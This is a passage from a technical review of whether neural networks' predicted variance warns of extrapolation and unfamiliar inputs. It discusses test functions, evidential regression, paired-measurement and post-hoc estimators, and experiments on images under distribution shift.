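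The noise here enters through the input, so its effect on y depends on how steep the curve is. The scatter in y is about 0.5 at x = 0, 0.1 at the left edge of the gap and 0.3 at the right edge. If a variance head connected the two edges with a straight line, its predicted variance would rise across the gap because of the noise.

### Sine curves with rising or falling noise

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, used y = sin(x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation

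σ(x) = 0.15 / (1 + e^(−x)).

They drew 1,000 training points between −3 and 3. Over that interval the noise rises from 0.007 to 0.143. A single network trained on the NLL closely matched both the mean and the noise inside the range and was overconfident outside it. (With the example of 0.4 sin(2πx), by contrast, training on the NLL already failed inside the range.)

The two edges of this function are very different tests. If the mean follows the tangents at −3 and 3, its error is 0.88 at both x = −5 and x = 5. The true noise standard deviation is 0.001 at x = −5 and 0.149 at x = 5. Even if a variance head predicted the noise perfectly at both points, the error would be about 880σ on the left and about 6σ on the right.

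Gustafsson and colleagues then compared several approximations to a Bayesian network between −7 and 7, again with HMC as the reference. Their score measures how much a method's predicted distribution differs from HMC's. The HMC distribution depends on an assumption about how the weights are distributed before training. Ensembles came closest to HMC, but when the researchers replaced the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent, two sampling methods came closer. Those methods had 256 times as much training as each ensemble member. When the researchers added momentum to gradient descent and cut that factor to 64, the ensembles were again closer than the two sampling methods. The ranking therefore depends on the optimiser and the amount of training as well as the method.

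An example by Valdenegro-Toro has the opposite trend in the noise. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, trained on sin(x) between −π and π with

σ(x) = 0.15 (1 + e^(−x)).

This falls from 3.6 at the left edge to 0.16 at the right. The figure's error bars widen outside the training range. The caption attributes the widening to the variance head, but the text describes the model as a deep ensemble, so the widening may come partly or entirely from disagreement between the members' means. The paper also argues that a variance output estimates only noise and that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires something more, such as an ensemble. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a variance head warns of extrapolation.

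The formula may also be a misprint. It matches the one Gustafsson and colleagues used except for a missing exponent of −1, and noise of 3.6 would obscure a sine wave that never exceeds 1. With the printed formula, a head's predicted variance could rise on the left just by continuing the trend in the noise. With the exponent restored, the noise falls towards the left. In both versions the noise has nearly levelled off on the right, so a strong rise there would be hard to explain by the noise.

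### Four methods on one curve

In May 2026, Haußmann and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, conformal prediction, a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble with a repulsion penalty, and plotted the 95% error bars for each. Inside the training range, all four methods reproduced the target about equally well and had similar error bars. Outside it, the error bars were visibly different because each method relies on its own assumptions there.

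The Gaussian process's main assumption is its kernel, the formula for how strongly values at two inputs are correlated. With a common type of kernel, the correlation fades with distance, so the error bar widens away from the training data until it reaches a size set by the kernel. Whether that is wide enough depends on the function. An interval of ±2 around zero contains sin(x) at every x, but it doesn't contain x³ once |x| exceeds about 1.26. The networks' assumptions are harder to inspect because they come from the architecture, the training loss and the approximation to the distribution over weights.

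The researchers also computed the pull of each test point, which is its error divided by the predicted standard deviation. Pulls should follow a standard normal distribution. They did inside the training range, but their distribution became wider and distorted for all four methods once the test included points outside it. Haußmann and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian process with a carefully chosen kernel can do better slightly outside the range, but conclude that no method has reliable coverage outside the range without further assumptions.

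Their test of the full domain pools inside and outside points, so its coverage depends on how many of each it contains. The cubic makes this concrete. Suppose a network fits it perfectly between −4 and 4, follows the tangents outside, and keeps σ = 3 everywhere. Its coverage at ±1σ, measured on new noisy targets, is then:

| Distance past the edge | Error of the mean | Coverage at ±1σ |
|---|---|---|
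| 0 | 0 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 46% |
| 0.75 | 7.2 | 8% |
| 1 | 13 | below 0.1% |

Overall coverage is 52% if the test inputs are spread evenly from −6 to 6, and 31% if they are spread evenly from −10 to 10. Neither figure shows that the error bars are fine up to a quarter of a unit past the edge of the training range and useless after one unit.

### How a test function can mislead

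A function whose noise grows towards both edges is especially likely to mislead. *Bayesian Predictive Coding* includes one, with mean −(x + 0.5) sin(3πx) and noise standard deviation 0.45 |x + 0.5|. The noise is zero at x = −0.5 and grows steadily in both directions. A variance head that learned this pattern and extended it would have wide error bars on both sides, just as if it had responded to the missing data. The paper sensibly uses this function to illustrate noise and the gapped cubic to illustrate uncertainty from missing data, rather than using the noise function for both.

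These functions differ mainly in what the noise does at each edge:

| Mean function | Training inputs | Noise at left edge | Noise at right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| x sin(x) | 0 to 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| x³ | −4 to 4 | 3 | 3 |
| sin(x), rising noise | −3 to 3 | 0.007 | 0.143 |
| sin(x), falling noise | −π to π | 3.6 | 0.16 |

Only the cubic has equal noise at both edges of the training range. On the other test functions, predicted variance can appear to work or fail as a warning depending on which side the tester plots.

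Testing a single trained network is also unreliable, because another seed can give the variance a different slope at the edge of the data. Suppose σ rises outside the data in 70% of training runs. Someone who trains three networks will see a rise in all three about a third of the time, and could easily conclude that it always happens. With twenty networks, the chance of seeing a rise in all of them is less than one in a thousand.

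### A fairer test

A fair protocol can combine the useful parts of these examples. The training inputs could fill the ranges from −4 to −1 and from 1 to 4, leaving a gap and two outer edges. The mean should be equally hard to extrapolate on both sides, as x², x³ and sin(x) are, so that any difference between the sides in the ratio of error to σ comes mostly from σ. Several hundred training points would keep scarce data from dominating the result.

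The tester trains on this curve with three kinds of noise: constant, rising from left to right, and falling from left to right. The falling noise should mirror the rising noise. If σ increases at the right edge with rising noise and at the left edge with falling noise, it is following the noise. If it increases at both edges in all three cases, the noise can't explain the increase. The hardest case is the edge toward which the noise falls, because σ has to increase there against the trend the head learned.

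Each setting needs many seeds, and every seed should change both the initial weights and the training sample. At each distance, the share of networks whose σ exceeds the alarm threshold is a better summary than the average σ. If nineteen networks predict σ = 0.5 and one predicts σ = 100, the average is about 5.5, which is far from what any of them predicts.

The tester should compute coverage separately for each distance from the nearest training point, and for the left side, the right side and the gap. The test targets should include fresh noise, because σ is meant to include it and coverage of the noise-free curve would be too high. With 1,000 test points at one distance, a coverage of 68% has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points for a given network. For ensembles, the tester should plot the average predicted variance and the disagreement as two curves, because their sum doesn't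 show whether the variance heads contributed to a warning.

### What a single input cannot show

With one input, a point can be outside the training data only by lying below it, above it or in a gap, and one plot can show all of these regions. With two inputs, a point can be within the range of each input and still be far from the training data. For example, if a network learned house prices from floor areas of 40 to 200 square metres and from one to eight rooms, a house of 40 square metres with eight rooms is within both ranges but probably far from every training house. Testing whether σ rises for such unfamiliar combinations requires a function of at least two inputs.

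Distance is also simple to define with one input, but with many inputs it depends on how much weight each one gets. Detlefsen and colleagues caution that ordinary distances often stop being useful in high dimensions, which could affect their own method.

The tests also covered variance networks inside generative models, which turn points in a small internal space into data. For an artificial dataset with four output values, the standard model's variance was low near the training data and arbitrary elsewhere. For images of handwritten digits, it was nearly constant. Neither pattern would have been easy to guess from the x sin(x) plot.

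If σ fails to rise outside the training range on a one-dimensional curve this simple, training on the NLL doesn't guarantee that it rises in general. Success on the same curve is much weaker evidence that σ rises elsewhere, because the test covers only two directions and a network with thousands of inputs can leave its training data in vastly more.

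## Noise and ignorance: can a variance head know that an input is new?

A plot of a test function shows whether σ rises outside the training range, but not why. A common argument holds that a variance head cannot respond to the newness of an input at all, so any rise must have some other cause. It has three premises:

- Training computes the loss only at training inputs.
- At a training input, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared residual.
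- At any other input, the architecture and the optimiser determine the predicted variance, because no data there can correct it.

The conclusion is that a high σ outside the training range is no evidence that the head has detected an unfamiliar input.

For example, the training range of the x² network ends at x = 3. If it has an exponential variance head and we add one more unit, c · relu(x − 3), to the raw variance output, σ at x = 10 becomes 33 times larger with c = 1 and 33 times smaller with c = −1. The NLL on the training data is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor the head whose larger σ would serve as a warning.

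Learning the noise better would not help either, because even a perfect noise estimate doesn't depend on how wrong the mean is.

### A depth network in unfamiliar rooms

The best-known experimental support comes from Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They trained a network on 400 outdoor photographs from the Make3D collection to predict depth, the distance from the camera, at every pixel. A laser scanner had measured the depths used for training. The network had a variance head, trained on a version of the NLL that uses absolute errors instead of squared ones.

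The researchers measured ignorance using dropout, with 50 runs per photograph. They tested on other Make3D photographs and on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes. They also repeated the training with half the data and with a quarter of it. The variances below are averages over all pixels.

| Training data | Test data | Root-mean-square error | Noise variance | Ignorance variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
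| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |

On the unfamiliar rooms, the ignorance variance nearly doubled, but the noise variance fell slightly. Kendall and Gal conclude that noise variance alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

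On familiar photographs, training on a quarter of the data instead of all of it made the squared error 2.2 times larger but raised the head's predicted noise variance by only 4%. The predicted variance therefore reflected almost none of the extra error from having less data.

The noise variance may have fallen on NYUv2 because the head predicted more noise for distant objects, and rooms contain few of those. A head that continued this pattern indoors would predict less noise there, just as a head continues a downward trend beyond the edge of a one-dimensional range. Training on rooms and testing outdoors might have raised the predicted noise variance instead.

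The experiment is also a limited test of an alarm, because it covers one pair of datasets and average variances don't show how many individual photographs an alarm would catch. Each network would also need its own threshold, since the ignorance variance was 4.87 for unfamiliar rooms after training on all the data but 7.73 for familiar scenes after training on a quarter of it.

In the same paper, a classifier trained on road scenes gave a different result. The measure of noise was the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. It rose from 0.111 on road scenes to 0.264 on indoor scenes. A regression variance head doesn't output entropy, but the rise shows that a quantity intended to measure noise can increase on unfamiliar inputs.

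### A network that is too small

The premise about the squared residual is correct, but residuals contain misfit as well as noise. Abbas and colleagues isolated the misfit by using a noiseless function, y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). They drew 5,000 training inputs between −1 and 2 and trained networks of three sizes: three hidden layers of 64 units, one layer of 2,048, and one layer of 64. In each case, a separate small network predicted the variance.

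Only the largest of the three networks fitted the curve. For the other two, the learned σ reliably tracked the errors inside the interval. Disagreement among ten separately trained networks did not track them, because the networks converged on similar wrong curves. Dropout also failed to track them, for much the same reason.

A variance head can therefore capture error that an ensemble misses. Abbas and colleagues call this error model inadequacy. A larger network would reduce it, but more data would not, since 5,000 points already describe the curve well. By the definitions used here, then, it is neither noise nor ignorance.

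They also found a practical use for it. In Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swings on a bar, and the learning program can use a learned model to simulate up to four steps ahead. A model with only four hidden units was so inaccurate that planning with it badly damaged learning. When the researchers gave less weight to simulations with a high accumulated variance, learning was faster with the same small model than with no model. When they based the weights on ensemble disagreement instead, performance collapsed later in training.

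The researchers measured how well σ tracked the error only on familiar inputs, using examples drawn from the stored experience on which the model was training. They make no claim about the learned variance outside the training distribution.

A rough calculation suggests that the benefit need not extend there. Suppose a small network learns x + sin(4x) but misses the faster wave, sin(13x). The average squared residual is then about 0.5, so σ is about 0.71 throughout the training interval. If the network continues along the tangent beyond x = 2, its slope is 0.42, while the true function has an average slope of 1. If σ also stays at 0.71, the error is about 5σ at x = 10 and 23σ at x = 30. The predicted σ correctly reflects that the network is too small, but it is no larger at x = 30 than at x = 1.

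If the misfit grows towards the edge of the training data, σ can still rise beyond it, but a network large enough to fit the data well has little misfit to cause this rise.

### Can an accidental rise still be useful?

The training data still influence σ outside the training range, because they shape the weights that determine how the raw output continues. But they include no points there to show whether the continuation is right.

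Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow. A rise in σ can be evidence of an unfamiliar input whatever caused it, provided it happens more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Suppose an alarm goes off for 1% of in-range inputs and 60% of out-of-range inputs, and that 5% of all inputs are out of range. When the alarm goes off, the probability that the input is out of range is

0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 76%.

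If the alarm also goes off for only 1% of out-of-range inputs, the probability stays at 5% and the alarm is useless. Both heads have the same NLL on the training data.

A Gaussian process also relies on an assumption, its kernel, to widen its error bars away from the data. But unlike a variance head's predicted variance, its error bars widen in every direction, whatever the random seed.

Training on the NLL therefore doesn't guarantee a warning, but the network may still give one. An engineer who has measured the 60% on one kind of unfamiliar input can use the alarm for that kind. Whether trained networks tend to predict higher variance on unfamiliar inputs has to be tested, and on some shifted images they do.

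### Deep evidential regression

Several researchers have tried to make a single network estimate its ignorance directly. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) is an influential attempt. An evidential network predicts a probability distribution over possible Gaussians for the target, rather than the single Gaussian predicted by a network with a variance head, so its output can represent uncertainty about the mean and variance themselves.

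The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which define

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν) and σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β).

The inverse-gamma is a standard distribution for positive quantities such as variances. The three quantities of interest then have simple formulas:

- prediction: E[μ] = γ
- noise: E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)
- ignorance: Var[μ] = β / (ν(α − 1))

The variance due to ignorance equals the noise variance divided by ν, just as the average of ν measurements has a variance ν times smaller than that of a single measurement. The output ν therefore acts as the number of imaginary measurements supporting the prediction. With a noise variance of 9, the standard deviation due to ignorance is 0.3 if ν = 100 and 9.5 if ν = 0.1.

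The data contain no targets for ν, so training has to infer it. Averaging over all the possible Gaussians gives a Student-t distribution for the measurement y, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. Its centre is γ, it has 2α degrees of freedom, and its squared width is

w² = β(1 + ν) / (να).

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of this distribution plus a penalty,

λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α),

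where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when the network claims a lot of evidence for a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

Amini and colleagues trained a network on x³ with inputs between −4 and 4 and found that its ignorance output grew outside that range. The method needs no examples from outside the range and runs the network only once per input. On nine small public datasets, its likelihoods were better than or comparable to those of five-member ensembles, and it took about a quarter of the time.

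### Why the loss cannot identify the ignorance

The difficulty lies in the formula for w². For a given α, the likelihood depends on β and ν only through their combination in the width, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Take α = 2 and a width of 3:

| ν | β | Noise variance | Ignorance variance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 16.4 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
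| 10 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 1.64 | 3 |

All three rows predict exactly the same distribution for y, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them, even though they differ tenfold or more in how they divide the total of 18 between noise and ignorance.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out this ambiguity and show that the penalty doesn't resolve it properly. Among outputs with the same likelihood, the penalty is lowest for the smallest ν. Noisy targets always leave some error, so a fully trained network would push ν towards zero at every training input, however much data it had there. It would then report nearly all of the noise as ignorance.

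Yet in practice the ignorance output grows outside the range. Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 1,000 training points and 50 random seeds, and saw the same growth. They attribute it to how ν changes during training. The gradient that shrinks ν is proportional to the current error, so ν falls quickly where early errors are large, then more slowly as the fit improves. Its final value depends mostly on how fast the network learned each part of the curve.

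The cubic may be an especially favourable test for such a mechanism. An untrained network outputs values near zero, so its early errors are close to |x³|, which is 64 at the edges and zero in the middle. If ν falls fastest near both edges and the network continues that trend outward, the ignorance output rises on both sides. Beyond ±4, no training errors shrink ν, so the network extrapolates it, as an ordinary variance head does with variance.

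The noise output was also too low. In the repeated experiment it peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7, although the true value was 3 at every input. The width of the Student-t distribution was approximately right, so the network had learned the total scatter but split it incorrectly between noise and ignorance. Meinert and colleagues propose using the width w as the noise and 1/√ν as a relative measure of ignorance, whose numerical value has no meaning on its own.

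When the noise in the data was ten times larger on one side than on the other, part of it leaked into the ignorance output. Dividing the error in the penalty by w reduced the leak.

Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) attributes the method's empirical success to an artefact of optimisation. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the learned ignorance may not vanish even with infinite data. A ν near zero would have this effect. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) report in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* that the standard evidential method for classifiers also mixes noise with ignorance and is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They propose estimating separately how common each input is, which adds the assumption that rare inputs deserve less trust.

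Another remedy estimates ignorance from uncertainty about the network's weights. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, state that networks that output only a mean and a variance cannot predict ignorance. They first train a mean network, then fit a variance network to its squared residuals, and finally train a Bayesian neural network for the mean with the noise held fixed. The spread of the Bayesian network's predictions measures ignorance.

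This design relies on a prior, an assumption made before training about which weights are plausible. Yi and Bessa use a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one for every weight. Their derivation of the noise estimate also assumes that the error of the predicted mean shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. If the mean network is too small, that assumption fails and the noise estimate again includes the misfit.

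Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) note in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* that both the evidential method and Kendall and Gal's approach often fail to distinguish noise from ignorance. Yi and Bessa cite a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues that found no method could reliably separate the two.

### Two responses for every input

Training on paired measurements can remove the ambiguity, at least inside the training range. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) train on triples (x, y₁, y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are independent measurements at the same input x.

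Suppose a network gives identical outputs for two equally common inputs, A and B. The true mean is +1 at A and −1 at B, and the noise variance is 0.25 at both. The network's best prediction for both inputs is a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.25. With one measurement per input, we couldn't distinguish that variance from pure noise.

If the network is also given a first measurement of 1.2, it should predict a second measurement near +1, because the 1.2 almost certainly came from A. The two measurements are therefore correlated in the network's predictions, with a covariance of 1. The true noise is independent from one measurement to the next, so this covariance comes entirely from the error of treating A and B alike. Subtracting it from 1.25 leaves the noise variance, 0.25.

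Foglia and colleagues prove this in general for a calibrated network, meaning one whose predicted distribution matches the true distribution averaged over all inputs that receive the same prediction. The predicted covariance then equals the variance of the true means within that group of inputs. If the trainer just uses each single measurement twice, the covariance equals the total variance and doesn't separate noise from ignorance.

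In practice, the network first predicts y₁ from x, then receives a value of y₁ as an extra input and predicts y₂. After training, the user draws M samples y_m from the first prediction and computes

covariance ≈ (1/M) Σ y_m · μ(x | y_m) − μ(x)²,

where μ(x | y_m) is the mean of the second prediction. If the first answer doesn't change the second prediction, the covariance is zero.

The test used x sin(x) between −6 and 6, with noise that was highest at x = 0 and almost absent at the edges. The covariance was large only outside the training range, and raising the noise didn't change it. With single measurements, it peaked at x = 0, as the noise did. The test is well chosen because the noise falls towards both edges, so a continuation of that trend can't explain why the covariance rises outside the range.

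They also trained a network on wind-tunnel measurements of lift and drag on a wing section, at air speeds from 7.3 to 14.1 metres per second, and tested it at 4.7. The average covariance was 13 times higher at the new speed, though it varied greatly over five training runs (0.0117 ± 0.0098). In a third test, the network predicted the noise of drone rotors with two to five blades. The covariance rose by 139% when the held-out rotor had two blades, which is at the end of the range, and by 49% when it had three. The predictions were also worse for the two-bladed rotor.

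Foglia and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover these cases, because a network need not be calibrated on inputs unlike its training data. They argue that a large covariance still signals a problem, since independent measurements cannot really be correlated. But a small covariance doesn't rule out a problem. The covariance is computed from network outputs that training never corrected outside the range, so it may be close to zero at an input where the prediction is badly wrong.

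### Reading the frozen prediction

Repeated measurements are common in laboratories but rare elsewhere. The method in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) needs only a trained network and a modest set of ordinary examples. Bramlage and Curio freeze the network f and train a second network on the NLL to predict its variance. The second network receives both the input x and the prediction f(x).

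The network f computes its prediction from x, so the prediction contains no information that isn't already in x. It can still make errors easier to recognise when the output has a lot of structure. For example, a depth map of an unfamiliar scene may have distortions that depth maps of familiar scenes lack. A single number gives much less evidence of an error. The x² network's output of 44 at x = 10 is higher than any of its outputs in the training range, but a network that had levelled off at 9 would return a value that looked normal.

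Bramlage and Curio show that a variance function exists that adds nothing for familiar predictions and grows as predictions become less familiar. But they also show that training will find it only if the data are sufficiently diverse and come from both inside and outside the original distribution.

Their experiments support this. The frozen network predicted depth in NYUv2 rooms, and the second network trained on about 3,000 of the same photographs. The predicted variance separated mirrored test photographs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for an earlier method that uses only the prediction and 0.97 for an ensemble of five networks. On street scenes, both of the added estimators did slightly better but still fell far below the ensemble.

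Adding blurred and recoloured photographs to the second network's training data markedly improved detection, though neither change resembles a mirrored room or a street. In a separate experiment, training with mirrored rooms raised the AUROC for street scenes from 0.6 to 0.99. The frozen network makes larger errors on altered photographs, so predicting a high variance now lowers the NLL on some inputs that the frozen network never trained on. The premise that the loss covers only the original training inputs therefore no longer holds.

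To check what the second network responds to, the researchers trained four depth networks, each on a different alteration: mirroring, recolouring, blurring or removing colour. They then gave the second network a normal photograph and the depth map predicted from its altered version. For each depth network, detection was weakest for the alteration it was trained on. The second network had never been exposed to any of the alterations, so it was responding at least partly to the quality of the depth map.

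## Images, molecules and other high-dimensional inputs

The best evidence that a variance head can respond to unfamiliar inputs comes from networks that take images as input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions often approach a constant as inputs move away from the training data. For a network trained on the Gaussian NLL, that constant prediction is a wide Gaussian, so the predicted variance tends to rise even though no term in the loss rewards higher variance on those inputs.

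### The best constant prediction

The constant in question is the output with the lowest training loss if the network has to ignore its input. Kang and colleagues call it the optimal constant solution. With squared error it is the average target, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training data. With the Gaussian NLL it has the mean and variance of all the training targets taken together:

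μ* = average of yᵢ

σ*² = average of (yᵢ − μ*)²

This variance includes the noise and all the variation that the network normally explains from the input. Suppose a network estimates people's ages from photographs. The training ages have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and the network usually predicts σ = 5. If it drifted all the way to the constant solution, it would output 40 ± 20 for every face.

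Those error bars would be the right size on average if the new faces had the same mix of ages as the training faces. They can be far too small when the targets also fall outside their training range. For the x² network, the constant solution is roughly 3 ± 2.7, and the true value at x = 10 is about 36σ away.

A drift towards σ* can also lower the predicted σ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half the training inputs and 10 for the other half, and the true means have a variance of 4, then σ* is about 7.4. An unfamiliar input whose predicted σ drifted all the way to σ* would get a smaller σ than the noisier half of the training data.

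### Eight datasets, two of them regression

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. They used cross-entropy and squared-error losses on the six datasets with class labels. The other two, which had numerical targets and were trained on the Gaussian NLL, are the ones relevant to variance heads. On UTKFace, the network predicted age from photographs of faces, and the shifted test sets contained the same kind of photographs with increasing amounts of blur. On SkinLesionPixels, the network predicted how many pixels in a close-up photograph of skin belong to a lesion. The training images came from Austria and the shifted test images from Australia.

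To measure how unusual a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. (The score can mislead. A test set made up entirely of one familiar kind of training image would also be easy to recognise.)

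For the Gaussian networks, they measured the distance to the constant solution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For two Gaussians it is

KL = log(σ*/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ*)²) / (2σ*²) − ½,

which is zero when the prediction equals the constant solution. On both regression tasks, this distance fell as the out-of-distribution score rose. The trend was much the same for the other losses, and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

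The distance can fall without σ rising. In the age example, a prediction of 70 ± 5 has a distance of 2.04 from the constant solution. If the mean drifted to 40 and σ stayed at 5, the distance would fall to 0.92, but the error bar would give no warning. Two smaller demonstrations provide more direct evidence that σ can rise. Kang and colleagues trained variance heads on handwritten digits and on small photographs of objects, and the predicted variance increased when they rotated images of the digit 6 or added noise to pictures of cars.

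### How the signal fades

In the proposed mechanism, a layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W, then adds its biases. In a trained network, W responds strongly to only a few directions in feature space, and the features of training images lie mostly along them. The features of a shifted image lie less along these directions, so Wφ is smaller. The next layer receives weaker features, which may also align poorly with its own weights, and the signal keeps shrinking through the layers. As it shrinks, the biases, which don't depend on the input, make up more of the output.

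The age example gives an idea of the effect on σ. Suppose the biases alone produce 40 ± 20, and the signal from one particular face changes this to 70 ± 5, which is accurate. With an exponential variance head, a weaker signal gives:

| Signal left | Predicted age | σ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 55 | 10 | 1.5σ |
| 25% | 47.5 | 14.1 | 1.6σ |
| 0% | 40 | 20 | 1.5σ |

The prediction gets worse, but the error bar grows with the error, as a warning should. This requires only that the mean and the log variance lose their signal at about the same rate.

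Kang and colleagues checked the steps separately. On rotated digits and noisy photographs, Wφ shrank in the later layers as the shift increased. The share of the features that lay along the main directions of the weights also fell. They found the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renderings. Adding or removing normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside a network, made little difference on the smaller datasets.

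Then they asked what the network would output if the signal near its end were zero. This output closely matched the constant solution for both a cross-entropy network and a squared-error network. They didn't make this comparison for a variance head, so the last step there is inferred by analogy with the other losses.

Their theory covers the much simpler case of two-class classifiers with ReLU activations and no biases in the hidden layers, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Such networks are called homogeneous. If they are deep and wide enough, each layer's weights concentrate on almost a single direction, and an input whose features have little component along that direction in at least one layer produces a small output. The measurements support the hypothesis that shifted inputs have such features, but the theorem does not prove it. A further result is that the value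 of a bias added to the last layer depends only on the training points closest to the decision boundary, so it matches the constant solution only if those points have a similar mix of labels to the whole training set.

The loss function determines whether the drift is useful. A network trained on squared error drifts toward an average target, which gives no sign that anything is wrong. Kang and colleagues used the drift deliberately in a classification task with ten classes, where a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Choosing any class without using the image earns −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Networks trained to predict the points abstained more often as the images became less like the training images, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

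### Shifts that strengthen the signal

The researchers also report failures. When they added impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, to the UTKFace photographs, the predictions moved away from the constant solution as the noise increased. The network's features grew instead of shrinking, and the predicted ages went up. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

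Blur and impulse noise both made photographs easier to tell apart from the training set, but only blur produced the drift. Blur removes the features that the network responds to, such as edges and texture, while impulse noise can add such features.

Adversarial images, altered slightly to make the network fail, were the other exception. On a digit classifier, they produced larger features than ordinary images in every layer, and their outputs were further from the constant solution. This fits the mechanism, because the alteration probably pushes the features towards the directions the weights respond to most.

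Kendall and Gal's depth network may be another counterexample, since its predicted noise variance fell slightly indoors. A room is unfamiliar to the network but full of sharp edges and surfaces, so there is no obvious reason for the signal to fade.

### Inputs that grow and inputs that lose structure

This drift seems to contradict the straight-line continuation described earlier, in which the output of a ReLU network usually keeps growing beyond the data. The two fit together once the size of an input is separated from its direction. Write |x| for the length of the input vector. For a ReLU network without biases,

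f(x) = |x| · f(x/|x|).

Doubling every input doubles the output exactly. Xu and colleagues increased the length of inputs without changing their direction, whereas Kang and colleagues changed the direction and kept the length roughly constant. Kang and colleagues' theory also assumes that every input has a length of at most 1. The same network's output can therefore shrink when an input turns away from the training directions and grow without limit when an input gets longer.

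An image, treated as a vector of pixel values, cannot get much longer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a completely white image is the longest possible vector, and it is only twice as long as a uniform mid-grey one. The vector can turn in thousands of directions, though, and many of those may produce only weak features. A single input variable has only two directions, positive and negative, and the training data often contain both, so x = 10 is new almost entirely because of its size.

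Which case applies depends on what can go wrong with the inputs. For a camera whose lens fogs up, the drift is a reasonable expectation. For floor areas, elapsed years, loads or speeds, the values can leave their old range altogether, and the slope at the edge of the data decides what σ does. Having many inputs doesn't change this: in a robot with two hundred sensors, one reading that runs to fifty times its usual value can dominate everything else. (A layer-normalisation step, which rescales each input's features to a fixed size, stops the growth. The constant that the output then approaches needn't be the optimal constant solution.)

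A simple check is to compare the size of the last hidden layer's features on new and held-out inputs, which doesn't require true values for the new inputs. If the features are smaller on the new inputs, the predictions are probably moving towards the constant solution. If they are larger, as they were with impulse noise, there is no reason to expect the predicted variance to rise.

### Image regression under real shifts

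Predicted variance may increase outside the training range, but by too little to be useful. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested this in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* on twelve image datasets, including SkinLesionPixels, which they had put together. Every network was a standard 34-layer image model. One version had a variance head, and another had constant-width error bars from conformal prediction. The researchers adjusted all the error bars to cover exactly 90% of the validation data, which came from the same source as the training data.

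They also used σ directly as an alarm, setting the threshold so that 5% of the validation images exceeded it. If the alarm responds to the shift, it should flag clearly more than 5% of the test images. The table gives averages over five networks.

| Task | What changed in the test images | Coverage, variance head | Coverage, constant width | Flagged by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells | nothing | 90% | 91% | 4% |
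| Counting cells | counts below and above the training range | 54% | 55% | 31% |
| Counting cells | counts in a gap in the training range | 66% | 64% | 3% |
| Angle of a chair | angles beyond both ends | 62% | 62% | 8% |
| Angle of a chair | angles in a gap | 69% | 66% | 2% |
| Wealth from satellite images | other African countries | 84% | 87% | 7% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | larger volumes | 73% | 60% | 31% |
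| Size of a brain tumour | other scans, split at random | 87% | 89% | 2% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Australia instead of Austria | 80% | 71% | 22% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | other hospitals | 59% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Area of buildings from the air | rural Austria instead of US cities | 70% | 64% | 29% |

On the skin images, σ behaved much as Kang and colleagues describe. It exceeded the threshold more than four times as often as on the validation data. The variance head's error bars covered more of the true values than constant error bars did, but their coverage still fell from 90% to 80%. The alarm would also be fairly weak. If 5% of a clinic's images came from the unfamiliar source, only about 19% of the alarms would be for those images.

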